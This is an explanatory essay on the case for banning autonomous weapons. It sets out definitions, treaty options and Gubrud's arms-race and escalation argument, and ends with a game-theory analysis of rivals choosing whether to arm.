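# Arguments for banning autonomous weapons to avert an arms race and protect human survival

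## What autonomous weapons are and what a ban would forbid

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. It may be a drone, a missile, a gun mount or an uncrewed boat, because the term describes what the weapon does. Some autonomous weapons use no artificial intelligence. Governments have debated them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms with excessively cruel or indiscriminate effects. In November 2026, as A News reported, they gave their experts two more years to work on an instrument and left open whether it will be legally binding.

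A ban would be a binding rule against making, holding or using autonomous weapons. People call for one on several grounds, including human survival. In June 2016 the physicist Mark Gubrud argued in IEEE Spectrum that autonomous weapons feed an arms race between nuclear powers and could start or escalate a war faster than people can stop it. Others add that such weapons could kill whole populations cheaply. A ban's effect on either danger would depend on which weapons it covers, and people disagree about that even when they define autonomous weapons in nearly the same words.

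### Who selects the target

The definition above follows the US Department of Defense policy *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The key word in the definition is "select". It excludes remotely piloted drones, because a pilot picks the target and fires, and missiles that home in on a target the gunner has already chosen, such as a tank. It also excludes software that only recommends targets, so long as a person decides which to strike. For this reason, the lawyer Aurel Sari, in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), calls the capacity to select a target without human intervention the core of the definition.

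The Harpy, an Israeli drone that dates from the early 1990s, can select and attack a target without human intervention. Its operators can launch it into an area without knowing where any target is. It circles, searches for radar emissions, compares each signal with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars, and dives on a match. If the radar stops emitting, the Harpy breaks off. People decide in advance that it may attack hostile radars and how close a match must be, but the drone selects the particular radar.

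The Phalanx gun, which navies mount on warships to shoot down incoming missiles, is harder to classify. It can fire without an order because no sailor could react in time. The United States told the United Nations in 2024 that the Pentagon wrote its definition to describe weapons like Phalanx, which navies have used for decades without controversy. Sauer (2016), in *Stopping 'Killer Robots'*, calls Phalanx "automatic" because it stays fixed to its ship, fires at objects and repeats preprogrammed actions within tight limits. An autonomous weapon in his sense would roam an open and changing environment for a long time and attack a variety of targets. Sauer admits that the distinction is artificial, since autonomy is a continuum. Klare (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War*, adds that Phalanx cannot go looking for targets and that a human operator is always present to take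 over. Under the plain functional definition, though, Phalanx is an autonomous weapon, and a treaty that adopted that definition would need an exemption to permit it.

### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers often describe human involvement in terms of a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and striking. The Altius, a drone from the US company Anduril, can illustrate all the positions a person may take in relation to this loop. It can recognise and track targets by itself, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026).

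With a human *in* the loop, the Altius drone finds a possible target and waits for the operator to approve or abort the strike. Anduril's chief executive described the drone's actual use this way in 2023, and the Pentagon would call this mode semi-autonomous. With a human *on* the loop, the Altius carries out the whole mission while the operator watches and can step in. Anduril has marketed the drone as able to work this way. With the human *out of* the loop, the drone would choose and strike its own target without supervision, either from launch or after jamming had cut the radio link. This use is hypothetical for the Altius, but it would not require a different airframe.

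The Pentagon counts both "on the loop" and "out of the loop" weapons as autonomous, because both can attack without further human input. A supervisor's ability to intervene depends on having enough time to do so. Having a person in the loop does not guarantee human judgment either. The United States gives the example of an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve whatever strikes the system recommends, and concludes that such a person exercises little if any judgment.

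The debate has therefore moved from whether a human is in the loop to human control, the requirement that a responsible person decides on each use of force. Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. The United States avoids it and asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a standard it deliberately keeps flexible because the right level varies with the weapon and the situation. Sauer worries that a government might one day decide that no human judgment at all is appropriate. There is some sign of movement in that direction. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* relates that an April 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine, reviewed by Bloomberg, foresees a shift from humans initiating actions to AI initiating them under human monitoring. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop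 for critical decisions.

### Why the boundary is disputed

In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, wrote that international forums had no agreed definition of autonomous weapons. Six months later the CCW's expert group settled on a working definition, which covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target with fatal results without an operator intervening. The group had dropped the word "identify" from its draft in May 2025 and restored it that December. It kept the word "lethal", although Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* lists more than a dozen delegations that saw no need for it, some because they considered lethality an effect of using a weapon and not a property of it.

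According to a United Nations transcript, the chair of the talks said the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. By that test, an Altius would seem to count as autonomous even when its operator approves every strike, because it could strike without approval. Just Security takes a different view, that a weapon's autonomy lies partly in the choice to let it act alone. A capability test covers many weapons that armies now use under close supervision, while a test based on practice lets a state change whether a weapon counts as autonomous by changing its orders or, as Sauer points out, by flipping a software switch.

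The chair also explained that the definition excludes a weapon if personnel have picked out a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation, but covers it if they name only a category and the machine finds the members. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm (many uncrewed vehicles that coordinate by software) against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for individual tanks across the area, it is hard to say whether a human or the swarm selected those targets.

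In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the philosophers Lundgren and Wood (2026) find the standard functional definition too broad for most purposes, because it covers landmines and might even cover a chatbot that picks out foreign users and sends them propaganda. Narrower definitions have other problems. The British defence ministry once reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that understand "higher-level intent and direction", which let it declare that it had no such weapons and planned none. The scholars Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard require that the weapon be able to change its own internal states. Lundgren and Wood object that nobody could test such a machine well enough to use it lawfully, so the definition itself decides the debate in favour of a ban. This objection seems right, although a definition that covered only supervised and well-tested weapons would decide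 the debate against one. Lundgren and Wood propose a broad base definition to which lawmakers add whatever matters for a particular rule, such as the level of autonomy, the functions the machine performs, whether it attacks people or objects, and whether it swarms.

Some analysts also want to widen the term. In *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argue that the software that assigns targets to hundreds of drones should itself count as an autonomous weapon once it can select and engage targets without an operator. They are not seeking a ban and want the United States to field such software sooner. But their point matters for any ban, because a rule that covered only the drone could miss the program that chose the target.

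### What "survival" means here

Most public objections to autonomous weapons are legal or moral. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. Critics doubt that software can make such judgments. It is also unclear who should be held responsible if a machine kills unlawfully, since, as Sauer notes, a machine cannot be court-martialed. Human Rights Watch also objects that algorithms violate human dignity by reducing the people they target to data points. The survival objection is separate. A drone that attacked only enemy submarines, and always identified them correctly, might satisfy every rule that protects civilians and still help to bring on a nuclear war.

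"Survival" covers two claims, and the evidence for one is not evidence for the other. One claim is that autonomous weapons could bring about a war between nuclear powers. The deaths would then come mainly from nuclear weapons, with the autonomous ones as a cause. Three terms from the study of war recur in this argument:

- An arms race is a competition in which each rival builds up its weapons in response to the other. Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, said in March 2016 that his country would not delegate lethal authority to machines, but that it might have to reconsider if a competitor proved more willing.
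- Crisis instability is a situation in which rivals in a crisis feel pressed to attack first or quickly. Klare's example is a swarm that hunts missile submarines. Those submarines give a state its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, and a government that expected to lose them might launch while it still could.
- Escalation is a move from peace to war, or from one level of violence to a higher one. Sauer compares opposing autonomous systems to stock-trading algorithms, which have interacted in costly ways that nobody foresaw. No military could test its systems in advance against an enemy's.

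The other claim is that autonomous weapons could themselves kill very large numbers of people. Bondar and Mande report that in Ukraine it typically takes three to six people to hit one target with a piloted drone. If software did their work, the number of victims would depend much less on how many people were willing to take part and more on how many machines someone could buy and launch.

Neither claim depends on a machine turning against its makers. In the submarine case, the swarm does the job its owners gave it, and the danger comes from how a frightened rival reacts. In the mass-killing case, a human wants the killing done.

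### The policy choices

A full ban would forbid states from developing, producing or using any weapon that meets the definition. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of civil society groups, sought such a ban in 2016. Sauer supported it but suggested exempting systems that only shoot down incoming munitions.

The coalition now asks for a two-tier approach, which would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and restrict the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) also wants to prohibit those that target people directly. It would let the others target only military objectives "by nature", roughly those that are military whatever their current use, such as tanks and military radars.

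Two-tier proposals can also be much more permissive. The United States and six allies have proposed two-tier draft articles that would forbid only weapons that no one could use lawfully, such as a system designed to target civilians. The expert group's draft of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would forbid much the same weapons and set limits for all others, including limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks.

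Binding regulation would write such limits into treaty law without forbidding any class of weapon. The stricter its rule on human control, the closer it comes to a ban. Sari argues that if a person had to make every legal determination before activation, no autonomous weapon could operate lawfully, because the specific target is unknown until the machine finds it.

The remaining choices create no new obligations. One is non-binding guidance, such as the Political Declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023 or a code of conduct that France and Germany once proposed. The other, which Russia favors, is to rely on existing law alone. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia's delegate saw no convincing case for additional restrictions or prohibitions, according to the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

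Applied to the weapons already described, the choices come out roughly as follows.

| Policy | Phalanx | Harpy | Altius hunting soldiers, no supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | Forbidden unless exempt | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Two-tier, no targeting of people | Allowed within limits | Allowed within limits | Forbidden |
| Two-tier, only inherently unlawful weapons forbidden | Allowed within limits | Allowed within limits | Allowed within limits, if lawful use is possible |
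| Binding regulation | Allowed within limits | Allowed within limits | Allowed if it meets the rule on human control |
| Non-binding guidance | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, perhaps discouraged |
| Existing law alone | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed where the attack is lawful |

Remotely piloted drones and software that only recommends targets remain legal under every one of these policies.

The two-tier treaty that the ICRC and the campaigners favour addresses the risk of mass killing much better than the risk of nuclear war. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, but submarine-hunting swarms would remain legal, subject to limits, because submarines are military objects. Anyone who mainly fears nuclear war therefore has reason to want either a full ban or an additional rule on weapons that threaten nuclear forces.

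Whether a rule covers building weapons or only using them also matters, because states can race to build weapons they never use. Under the December 2025 draft, states were to take its prohibitions into account in design and development as well as use. Russia, the United States and others then insisted on changes, and the version the experts adopted in September 2026 no longer refers to design and development, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

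## Gubrud's 2016 argument, step by step

Gubrud made his case in *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?*, a guest post that the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published on 1 June 2016. He was then an adjunct in a peace, war and defence programme at the University of North Carolina. He thought the debate about killer robots had focused on morality and law and paid too little attention to the danger of war.

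He begins by setting aside the question that occupied most of that debate. Supporters of autonomous weapons say machines might spare soldiers and civilians, because people under extreme stress sometimes commit atrocities. Opponents say machines will malfunction and kill innocent people. Gubrud thinks the two sides could argue forever about which would happen more often if all else stayed the same, but he says it would not, because pursuing these weapons would stimulate an arms race.

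### The premises and the conclusion

Gubrud does not number his premises. In order, with a label for the kind of claim each one makes, they are:

1. The major powers believe that they cannot let an enemy have a monopoly on autonomous weapons. (Empirical)
2. The states that pursue these weapons most vigorously have nuclear arms. (Empirical)
3. As combat gets faster, commanders will have to let machines decide when to fire and at what. (Prediction)
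4. Rival networks of autonomous weapons, which hostile teams design in secret, will interact in ways that nobody intended. (Prediction, drawn from experience with other complex software)
5. A false alarm or an unintended clash could therefore start a war, or escalate one, before people can stop it. (Prediction)
6. Most people dislike the idea of machines deciding to kill, and this shared aversion offers a clear line at which states could halt the arms race. (Empirical as to the aversion, a prediction as to the line, and a value judgement in so far as Gubrud thinks people should trust the aversion)

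He concludes that states should ban autonomous weapons as fast and as hard as they can, and should insist on human control.

Someone could accept all six premises and still reject this conclusion, because it also depends on a value judgement and a further prediction. The value judgement is that the risk of war between great powers outweighs any military advantage the weapons would bring or lives they would save. Gubrud raises this by asking whether people want to take the risk. The prediction is that a ban would reduce the danger, which would be wrong if one side cheated and gained a decisive edge over the other.

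Gubrud writes that human-controlled robots could often be just as effective as autonomous ones, but he also expects speed to make delegating decisions to machines a necessity. These claims are in some tension, but they are compatible if the ban binds both sides. A force that waits for human decisions may be too slow against an autonomous enemy but fast enough against one that also waits. The argument therefore supports a mutual ban much better than it supports one country giving up the weapons alone.

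### Rivalry and speed

The arms-race part of Gubrud's argument depends only on governments believing that they must not fall behind. That belief could drive a race even if the weapons turned out to be less useful than their supporters expect.

His evidence is mostly that Russia and China have imitated the United States. The US Navy opened a laboratory for autonomous systems in 2012, and Russia set up a military robotics laboratory the following year. Dmitry Rogozin, the Russian deputy prime minister who oversaw the arms industry, called for robots that could strike on their own and pointed to American achievements. Gubrud wrote in The New Atlantis (2015) that China had a counterpart to every type of American drone. This looks like an arms race, although the same pattern could arise if several countries adopted the same commercial technology at about the same time. Gubrud saw one hint that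 China might accept limits. At United Nations talks in 2014, its delegation objected to an American suggestion to focus on legal reviews of new weapons, because countries without autonomous weapons would have nothing to review.

Gubrud supports the claim that speed will force delegation mainly by citing Robert Work, the US deputy defence secretary and leading advocate of the "Third Offset", a plan to preserve American military superiority through artificial intelligence and robotics. In *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, Work (2015) described two earlier offsets, battlefield nuclear weapons in the 1950s and precision-guided weapons from the 1970s. He said that fighting in Ukraine had shown a "new speed of war, driven by automated battle networks", that China was investing heavily in robotics, and that Russia's chief of general staff was preparing for a roboticised battlefield.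 But Work drew the opposite conclusion from Gubrud's. He thought that nothing could damage the world order more than a collision between great powers, and that a clear technological lead was among the best ways to deter one.

Gubrud quotes Work as saying that the United States might need to "delegate authority to machines" because people cannot operate at the same speed. He does not quote Work's pledge, made at a Washington Post event, not to delegate lethal authority. According to the Daily Herald's *The killer robot threat*, Work allowed an exception only for things that outpace human reactions, "like cyber or electronic warfare". Work also said that rivals might choose differently for a reason unrelated to speed. Authoritarian governments might like weapons that act independently because they would keep the power to act among a few leaders.

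At the same event, the interviewer asked Work what the United States would do if an enemy did give robots lethal authority. According to Breaking Defense's *DepSecDef On Boosted Humans & Robot Weapons* (2016), he "danced around a bit", talking instead about the difference between assisting soldiers with computers and modifying them genetically. Work's remarks therefore support a conditional version of Gubrud's prediction, in which the United States delegates lethal authority to machines if its rivals do. The US targeting doctrine of April 2026 contains similar reasoning. According to NDTV, it warns that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine describes only what might become necessary, but it cites the same two pressures that Gubrud named, speed and rivalry.

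### From a false alarm to a war

Gubrud fears an accident that would unfold roughly like this. Two nuclear powers confront each other in a crisis, each with ships, drones and missiles linked in an automated network. One network wrongly registers an attack, or treats an ambiguous move as one. Its weapons fire without waiting for approval, and the other side's weapons fire back. By the time officers establish that the alarm was false, fighting is under way and may be moving too fast for them to stop.

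Even if each network did exactly what its designers intended, the combination could be disastrous, because neither team knows how the other's software will behave. Gubrud had made a related point in November 2012 in *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, an essay for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics who campaign on the issue. He wrote that keeping such a confrontation stable would be a hard engineering problem even if the engineers were cooperating, and here they would be working against each other.

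He supports this with analogies. Complex software often fails in unexpected ways, particularly when competing programs interact. In several Cold War crises, one person or a few people chose not to take the next step towards war, where a machine would have executed its program. He also compares the present with the military planning that preceded the First World War. These comparisons make the sequence plausible, but Gubrud does not model any of its steps or estimate how likely they are.

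Gubrud gives the least attention to the last step, from conventional to nuclear war. He grants that a war between the United States and China or Russia might not become nuclear. His argument depends on the view that such a war would still be dangerous enough to avoid.

### How the argument developed

Gubrud traces his view to 1988, when a US Navy air defence system mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner. He accepts that human error seems to have been decisive, but he also blames the crew's reliance on complex automation under time pressure. A ban on machine decisions would not have directly prevented such an accident, since people were still making the decisions. Gubrud drew from the incident a more general model of how an accidental war might start.

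At the time, Gubrud was an intern at the Federation of American Scientists in Washington, assigned to propose arms control for nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small structures. He decided that banning tiny versions of existing guns made little sense, and that it would be better to identify the new things the technology would make possible. One of the first he thought of banning was a machine's decision to kill. The ban therefore began as a way to interrupt a broader arms race at a point where he expected most people to agree.

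Gubrud described the breadth of that race in an early conference paper, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. He argued that nuclear weapons had produced a stalemate, which self-replicating factories or advanced artificial intelligence could end. Rivals would feel pressure to begin a military build-up first. Once their forces were in close contact at sea and in space, whoever struck first would have an advantage. Nuclear weapons might become vulnerable to new forms of attack, and leaders would have less time to decide. The 2016 article keeps the arms race and the shrinking decision time but does not develop the claim about vulnerable nuclear forces. It therefore relies mainly on the risk of accidental war, and barely discusses whether a government might attack deliberately for fear of losing its ability to retaliate.

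In *Anticipating military nanotechnology*, Altmann and Gubrud (2004) called for a prohibition on autonomous killer robots and wrote that a human should decide when to attack a target. Jürgen Altmann, a German physicist, founded ICRAC in 2009 with Peter Asaro, Noel Sharkey and Rob Sparrow. Its *Mission Statement* (2009) proposed only that governments discuss a prohibition. Gubrud went further at the group's Berlin workshop in October 2010, suggesting that human control be declared a principle in its own right. A majority of the participants endorsed a statement calling it unacceptable for machines to decide on the use of force in war. They expected the rule to make armed robots less effective in combat, particularly against each other, and welcomed this as a form of arms control.

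Gubrud did not try to derive the principle of human control from existing law, and his 2012 essay explains why. The laws of war do not demand perfection in telling civilians from combatants, and a commander may lawfully accept some risk of error. A robot that could recognise people carrying weapons might make mistakes and still do less harm than a 500-pound bomb dropped on the roof of a building that may contain civilians. Gubrud wrote that if harm to civilians were the main concern, that would suggest regulating the weapons and going slowly rather than banning them. As a campaigner for a ban, he therefore has to base his case on the principle of human control and the danger of war.

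Gubrud's principle also requires a human decision behind violence against property and other machines, so that states cannot turn robots loose on one another as proxies. His ban would therefore cover submarine-hunting swarms, which would remain legal under a treaty that banned only the targeting of people.

Gubrud's next works put more emphasis on the arms race. His 2013 talk, *Stopping Killer Robots: Considerations for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, described a fast-moving robot arms race with severe implications for nuclear arms control. His January 2014 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Stopping killer robots*, compared the justifications for robotic weapons with those that had driven the Cold War. He reasoned that autonomous weapons were a great threat because they could be militarily potent, and that the major powers would therefore not seriously consider a ban without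 substantial public pressure. He advised campaigners to talk about global peace and security as well as the offence to humanity.

### The dispute over Directive 3000.09

Much of Gubrud's evidence that the United States was leading the race comes from his reading of *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense issued as Directive 3000.09 on 21 November 2012. Gubrud thought the policy cleared the way for autonomous weapons, though many people saw it as cautious.

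The 2012 text sent three kinds of weapon through the Pentagon's ordinary approval process:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that a human operator has selected. They may use lethal force.
- Autonomous weapons under human supervision that defend a crewed base or vehicle against incoming attacks, provided that they do not select people as targets.
- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal means such as jamming against equipment.

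Any other autonomous weapon needed the approval of two undersecretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development and again before fielding. They had to ensure, among other things, that commanders could exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", that the designers had minimised the risk of unintended attacks, and that lawyers had reviewed the weapon. If there was an urgent military need, the deputy secretary could waive every requirement except the legal review.

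In September 2013 Gubrud published *US killer robot policy*, a close reading of the directive. It appeared first in the Bulletin and then through ICRAC. Some commentators had taken the directive's ten-year expiry date for a moratorium, but a Pentagon spokesman told Gubrud that the date was routine and that the policy was "not a moratorium on anything". Gubrud argued that the directive overrode years of resistance inside the armed forces. In 2003, senior military lawyers had doubted that they could ever approve autonomous weapons. The Air Force had cancelled a small missile that would have circled over a battlefield looking for tanks, launchers or people. In 2012 an advisory board, in a report Ashton Carter had commissioned, complained of "material obstacles" to the acceptance of autonomy within the department. Carter then signed the directive. This sequence is reasonable evidence, though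 not proof, that he wanted to remove obstacles rather than add them.

By 2016 Gubrud wrote that the directive had instructed the Pentagon to begin developing, acquiring and using these weapons. That somewhat overstates the text, which assigns responsibilities for developing and using them and instructs commanders to integrate them into mission planning, but does not order anyone to build a particular weapon.

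He was most concerned about the semi-autonomous category. Such a weapon may find, track, identify and prioritise possible targets, decide when to fire and home in, as long as a person has selected the target. The directive defines target selection only as the determination that a particular target or group is to be engaged. Gubrud asked whether the operator must name a ship, or whether a type, a location or a pattern of behaviour would be enough. He also pointed out that a machine that needs only a human "go" could easily be altered to work without one.

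His main example was the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, which Lockheed Martin was preparing for deployment in 2018. Gubrud (2015) writes that the missile could steer around unexpected threats, search for an enemy fleet, pick out one ship among others and plan its final approach, all without human contact. In December 2013 he asked officials whether this made it an autonomous weapon, but they did not answer. A New York Times reporter later confirmed that the Pentagon considered it semi-autonomous, which exempted it from senior review.

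Paul Scharre, a principal author of the directive, and the political scientist Michael Horowitz defended the category of semi-autonomous weapons, which they said attack only what "a human has decided" to attack. They wanted to reserve the word "decision" for people. They noted that a German Second World War torpedo could home in on the noise of a ship's propeller, and argued that if such weapons counted as autonomous, there would be no reason for the debate.

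Gubrud replied that the concern was about future weapons. The missile approaches a ship it has not encountered before, compares radar and infrared signals with a database, and attacks if the match exceeds a threshold. The threshold must be lower than certainty, or the missile would never hit anything. In his view the machine is then making a decision, whatever a distant commander intended. Just Security notes that the Pentagon's current examples of a specific target group include a particular flotilla of enemy vessels. By that standard, a commander who sends the missile against a known fleet has selected the target. Both descriptions seem accurate, and the disagreement is over whether recognising a chosen target should count as selecting it.

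The need for someone to launch the missile matters more to the survival argument. The missile could sink the wrong ship and escalate a conflict, but it could not start one unless someone launched it. Gubrud's scenario, in which networks start fighting by themselves, requires weapons with standing permission to fire. Under the 2012 directive, supervised defences of crewed ships and bases could have that permission without senior review, but only to intercept attacks. An offensive weapon that selected its own targets would have needed the three signatures.

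The directive also contains restraints that the 2016 article does not mention. If an uncrewed vehicle with semi-autonomous weapons loses its radio link, it must not select new targets. Testers must look for "unanticipated emergent behavior" in complex environments, which is close to the danger Gubrud describes. In 2013, he responded to the testing rules by arguing that no analysis or field trial could find every fault, especially when an enemy was also searching for them. The objection is fair because the Pentagon cannot test its weapons against an enemy's secret systems.

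Other readers put more weight on the review. The Washington think tank CSIS agreed in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022) that the directive neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop, but it called the senior review "incredibly rigorous". A 2013 HuffPost commentary welcomed the directive as a first step because it made clear who was responsible for guidelines and testing. Even Human Rights Watch (2013), which wanted a ban, worried that the United States might not stick with its policy if other nations began to develop the weapons, a worry that makes sense only if the policy imposed some restraint.

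The two readings agree on most of what the directive permits. They differ on whether the review would stop weapons or merely process them, and later evidence partly supports each side. One person told Breaking Defense (2023) that it had not been clear how to begin a review, a problem the revised directive of January 2023 was meant to fix. This suggests that the procedure had been less developed than its admirers implied. Horowitz, by then a Pentagon official, called the revisions relatively minor, and Human Rights Watch (2023) also found no radical change. It accepted that the Pentagon was serious about having rules and processes, but considered them an inadequate response to the risks.

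According to Just Security, a natural reading of the policy in July 2026 was that the US military did not authorise deploying offensive, fully autonomous weapons, and no reports contradicted this, though the Pentagon had not said so directly. This favours the cautious reading. But only doctrine and policy keep some capable weapons semi-autonomous, the weakness Gubrud identified in 2013. The White House has since ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, as part of an effort to speed up military use of AI.

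### Rules of the road or a simple ban

Scharre had suggested a milder remedy for machines that act on their own. As Gubrud reports it, governments would negotiate "rules of the road" and keep people in battle networks as "fail-safes". Gubrud doubted that people could do this job, because they would struggle to stay calm while their machines were signalling an attack. By the time they had sorted out a false alarm, the weapons might already be fighting.

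His point about calm is weaker, because it also applies to his own proposal. Under a ban, people would still have to decide whether to fire while automated sensors warned of an attack, as the crew did in 1988. He also credits human judgement with preventing disaster in the Cold War, so he cannot think that people always fail under such pressure. His point about timing is stronger, because a person whose approval is needed can prevent the first shot by doing nothing, while a supervisor has to notice the error and intervene in time.

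Gubrud then argues that a ban would be easier to negotiate than regulation. If nations cannot agree on the simple idea of a verified ban, he writes, they are less likely to agree on "some complicated system of rules and safeguards". The principle that machines must not decide to kill is simple enough for governments and the public to understand without studying how each weapon works. A rule that everyone recognises may also be easier to defend than a set of technical limits. Gubrud and Altmann had already suggested verifying compliance through encrypted records of human decisions.

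But the treaty that Gubrud himself outlined in 2015 is not simple. He accepted that nobody could plausibly ban every existing weapon that operates autonomously, and proposed a list of exceptions:

- The treaty could leave out landmines and missiles that fly to fixed coordinates, because other agreements already deal with them.
- Defences against incoming munitions could remain, under human supervision, with limits on range and a ban on automatic return fire.
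- Weapons that need only a person's final approval would have to meet standards of meaningful human control.
- Weapons that hunt for their targets, such as the anti-ship missile, would be forbidden outright or, failing that, subject to strict limits.

Gubrud expected "bargaining and compromise" over all of this. His principle is simple, but the treaty would be complicated, and much of the negotiation would concern the same definitions and safeguards that regulation would need. He might answer that negotiators who begin from a prohibition will end up with narrower exceptions. He thinks it matters more that states draw a line than exactly where they draw it.

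Agreement also depends on how much governments must give up, not only on how complex the rules are. A government that wants autonomous weapons may accept an elaborate rule that requires it to give up little and refuse a simple one that requires it to give up a lot. Failure to agree on a ban would then be weak evidence about whether governments would accept more modest rules.

### What Gubrud concedes

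Gubrud concedes that an intelligent autonomous weapon could sometimes cause less harm than a more destructive "dumb" one, if those were the only choices. He argues that there would often be other choices, since a remotely controlled weapon might do as well and it might be possible to avoid violence altogether. The concession does little to weaken the survival argument, which does not rest on harm to civilians.

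He also concedes that governments may never let machines launch nuclear weapons. The decision to start a nuclear war would then remain with leaders, but they might have to make it in the middle of a conventional war that none of them had intended. Many governments would find it easier to promise to keep people in charge of nuclear launches than to ban autonomous weapons, but that promise would remove only part of the danger he describes.

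Finally, Gubrud called a ban "probably an essential step" towards ending the arms race, but not a complete solution, and regarded conflict between people as the underlying problem. He was unsure whether Russia and China could be persuaded to join, and complained that the United States was not even trying. In 2015 he had suggested that the United States say it would develop autonomous weapons if necessary but would prefer arms control. This is closer to Work's position than either man's tone suggests. Both accepted that the United States might build the weapons if its rivals did, but Gubrud wanted it to seek an agreement first.

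## Theory: how rivalry and machine speed could lead to war

Gubrud predicted that rivals would race to build autonomous weapons and that the weapons might then start a war nobody intended, but he did not model either process. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can describe the arms race more precisely. Scholars of nuclear strategy have explained how machine speed might turn a crisis into a war, and others have replied that the danger is smaller than this suggests.

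### The arms race as a game

In a simple model, two rival states must each decide whether to build autonomous weapons without knowing what the other will do. The table shows how one state ranks the outcomes, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). The other state ranks its own outcomes the same way.

| | Rival abstains | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| State abstains | 3 | 1 |
| State arms | 4 | 2 |

If its rival abstains, a state scores 4 by arming and 3 by abstaining. If its rival arms, the state scores 2 by arming and 1 by abstaining. Each state therefore does better by arming, whatever its rival does. Both arm and score 2, although each would have scored 3 if both had abstained. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even if neither government is aggressive or misjudges the other.

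*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theory scenarios for testing AI models, includes one in which a defence minister negotiates limits on autonomous weapons with the country's main rival. The minister's laboratories are already flying prototypes. Mutual limits would preserve rough parity and make accidental escalation less likely, but the worst outcome for the minister is to accept limits while the rival secretly builds swarms.

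In an arms race, though, governments choose again every year and can respond to what the other side did. Suppose each state abstains as long as its rival has abstained, and arms permanently once the rival arms. If both keep abstaining, each scores 3 in every round. A state that arms first scores 4 in that round and 2 in every later one.

Whether cheating pays depends on how much a government cares about the future. Let *d* be the weight it gives to the next round compared with the present one, between 0 and 1. Then:

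- Abstaining is worth 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + …, which equals 3/(1 − *d*).
- Cheating is worth 4 + 2*d* + 2*d*² + …, which equals 4 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*).

Abstaining is at least as good as cheating when *d* is at least (4 − 3)/(4 − 2) = 0.5. The numerator is what a state gains in the round it cheats, and the denominator is what it loses per round when its rival arms in response. A government with a weight of 0.9 values abstaining at 30 and cheating at 22, so it abstains. With a weight of 0.3, the values are about 4.3 and 4.9, so it cheats.

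Restraint is possible under these conditions but is not guaranteed. If each government expects the other to arm every year, both will arm however much they care about the future. The threshold would rise to 0.75 if a lead in autonomous weapons were worth 6 instead of 4, or to about 0.71 if the lead were still worth 4 but cheating went unnoticed for two rounds. If the lead were decisive, so that the rival could never catch up and retaliate, restraint would fail at any weight below 1.

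Fear of accidents favors restraint, but less than one might expect. The accidents Gubrud describes mostly require two automated forces facing each other, so they reduce the score for mutual arming but not the score for arming alone. If mutual arming scored 1.5 instead of 2, the threshold would fall to 0.4, but both states would still arm in a single round, because abstaining against an armed rival scores only 1. A state would prefer to abstain against an armed rival only if mutual arming scored below 1, and even then each state would hope to be the one that armed.

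### If states prefer mutual restraint

If both states would rather abstain together than arm alone, the top two scores swap, so mutual restraint scores 4 and arming alone scores 3. A state that expects its rival to abstain now wants to abstain too. It still arms if it expects its rival to arm, because mutual arming scores 2 and abstaining alone scores 1. Mutual restraint and mutual arming are both stable, and which one occurs depends on whether the states trust each other to abstain. With these scores, a state should abstain if it thinks the chance that its rival will abstain is above 50%.

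*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) calls this a "trust dilemma" and cites earlier work that applies the term to the race to build superintelligence, on the grounds that the race itself would greatly increase the risk of great-power war and loss of control. The argument does not necessarily apply to autonomous weapons, because a government might well want to be the only one that has them. Robert Work's view that a clear technological lead deters war suggests that some officials do. But a lead would be worth less if it frightened a nuclear-armed rival into keeping its missiles ready to launch.

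In the prisoner's dilemma, a treaty has to make cheating unattractive, which requires a way to detect and punish it. In the trust dilemma, a treaty mainly has to reassure each government that the other will abstain, and visible restraint might be enough to start with. Officials' statements do not show which game they are playing. Work's conditional pledge not to delegate lethal authority, for example, would fit either a trust dilemma or restraint in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

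### Arms race or security dilemma

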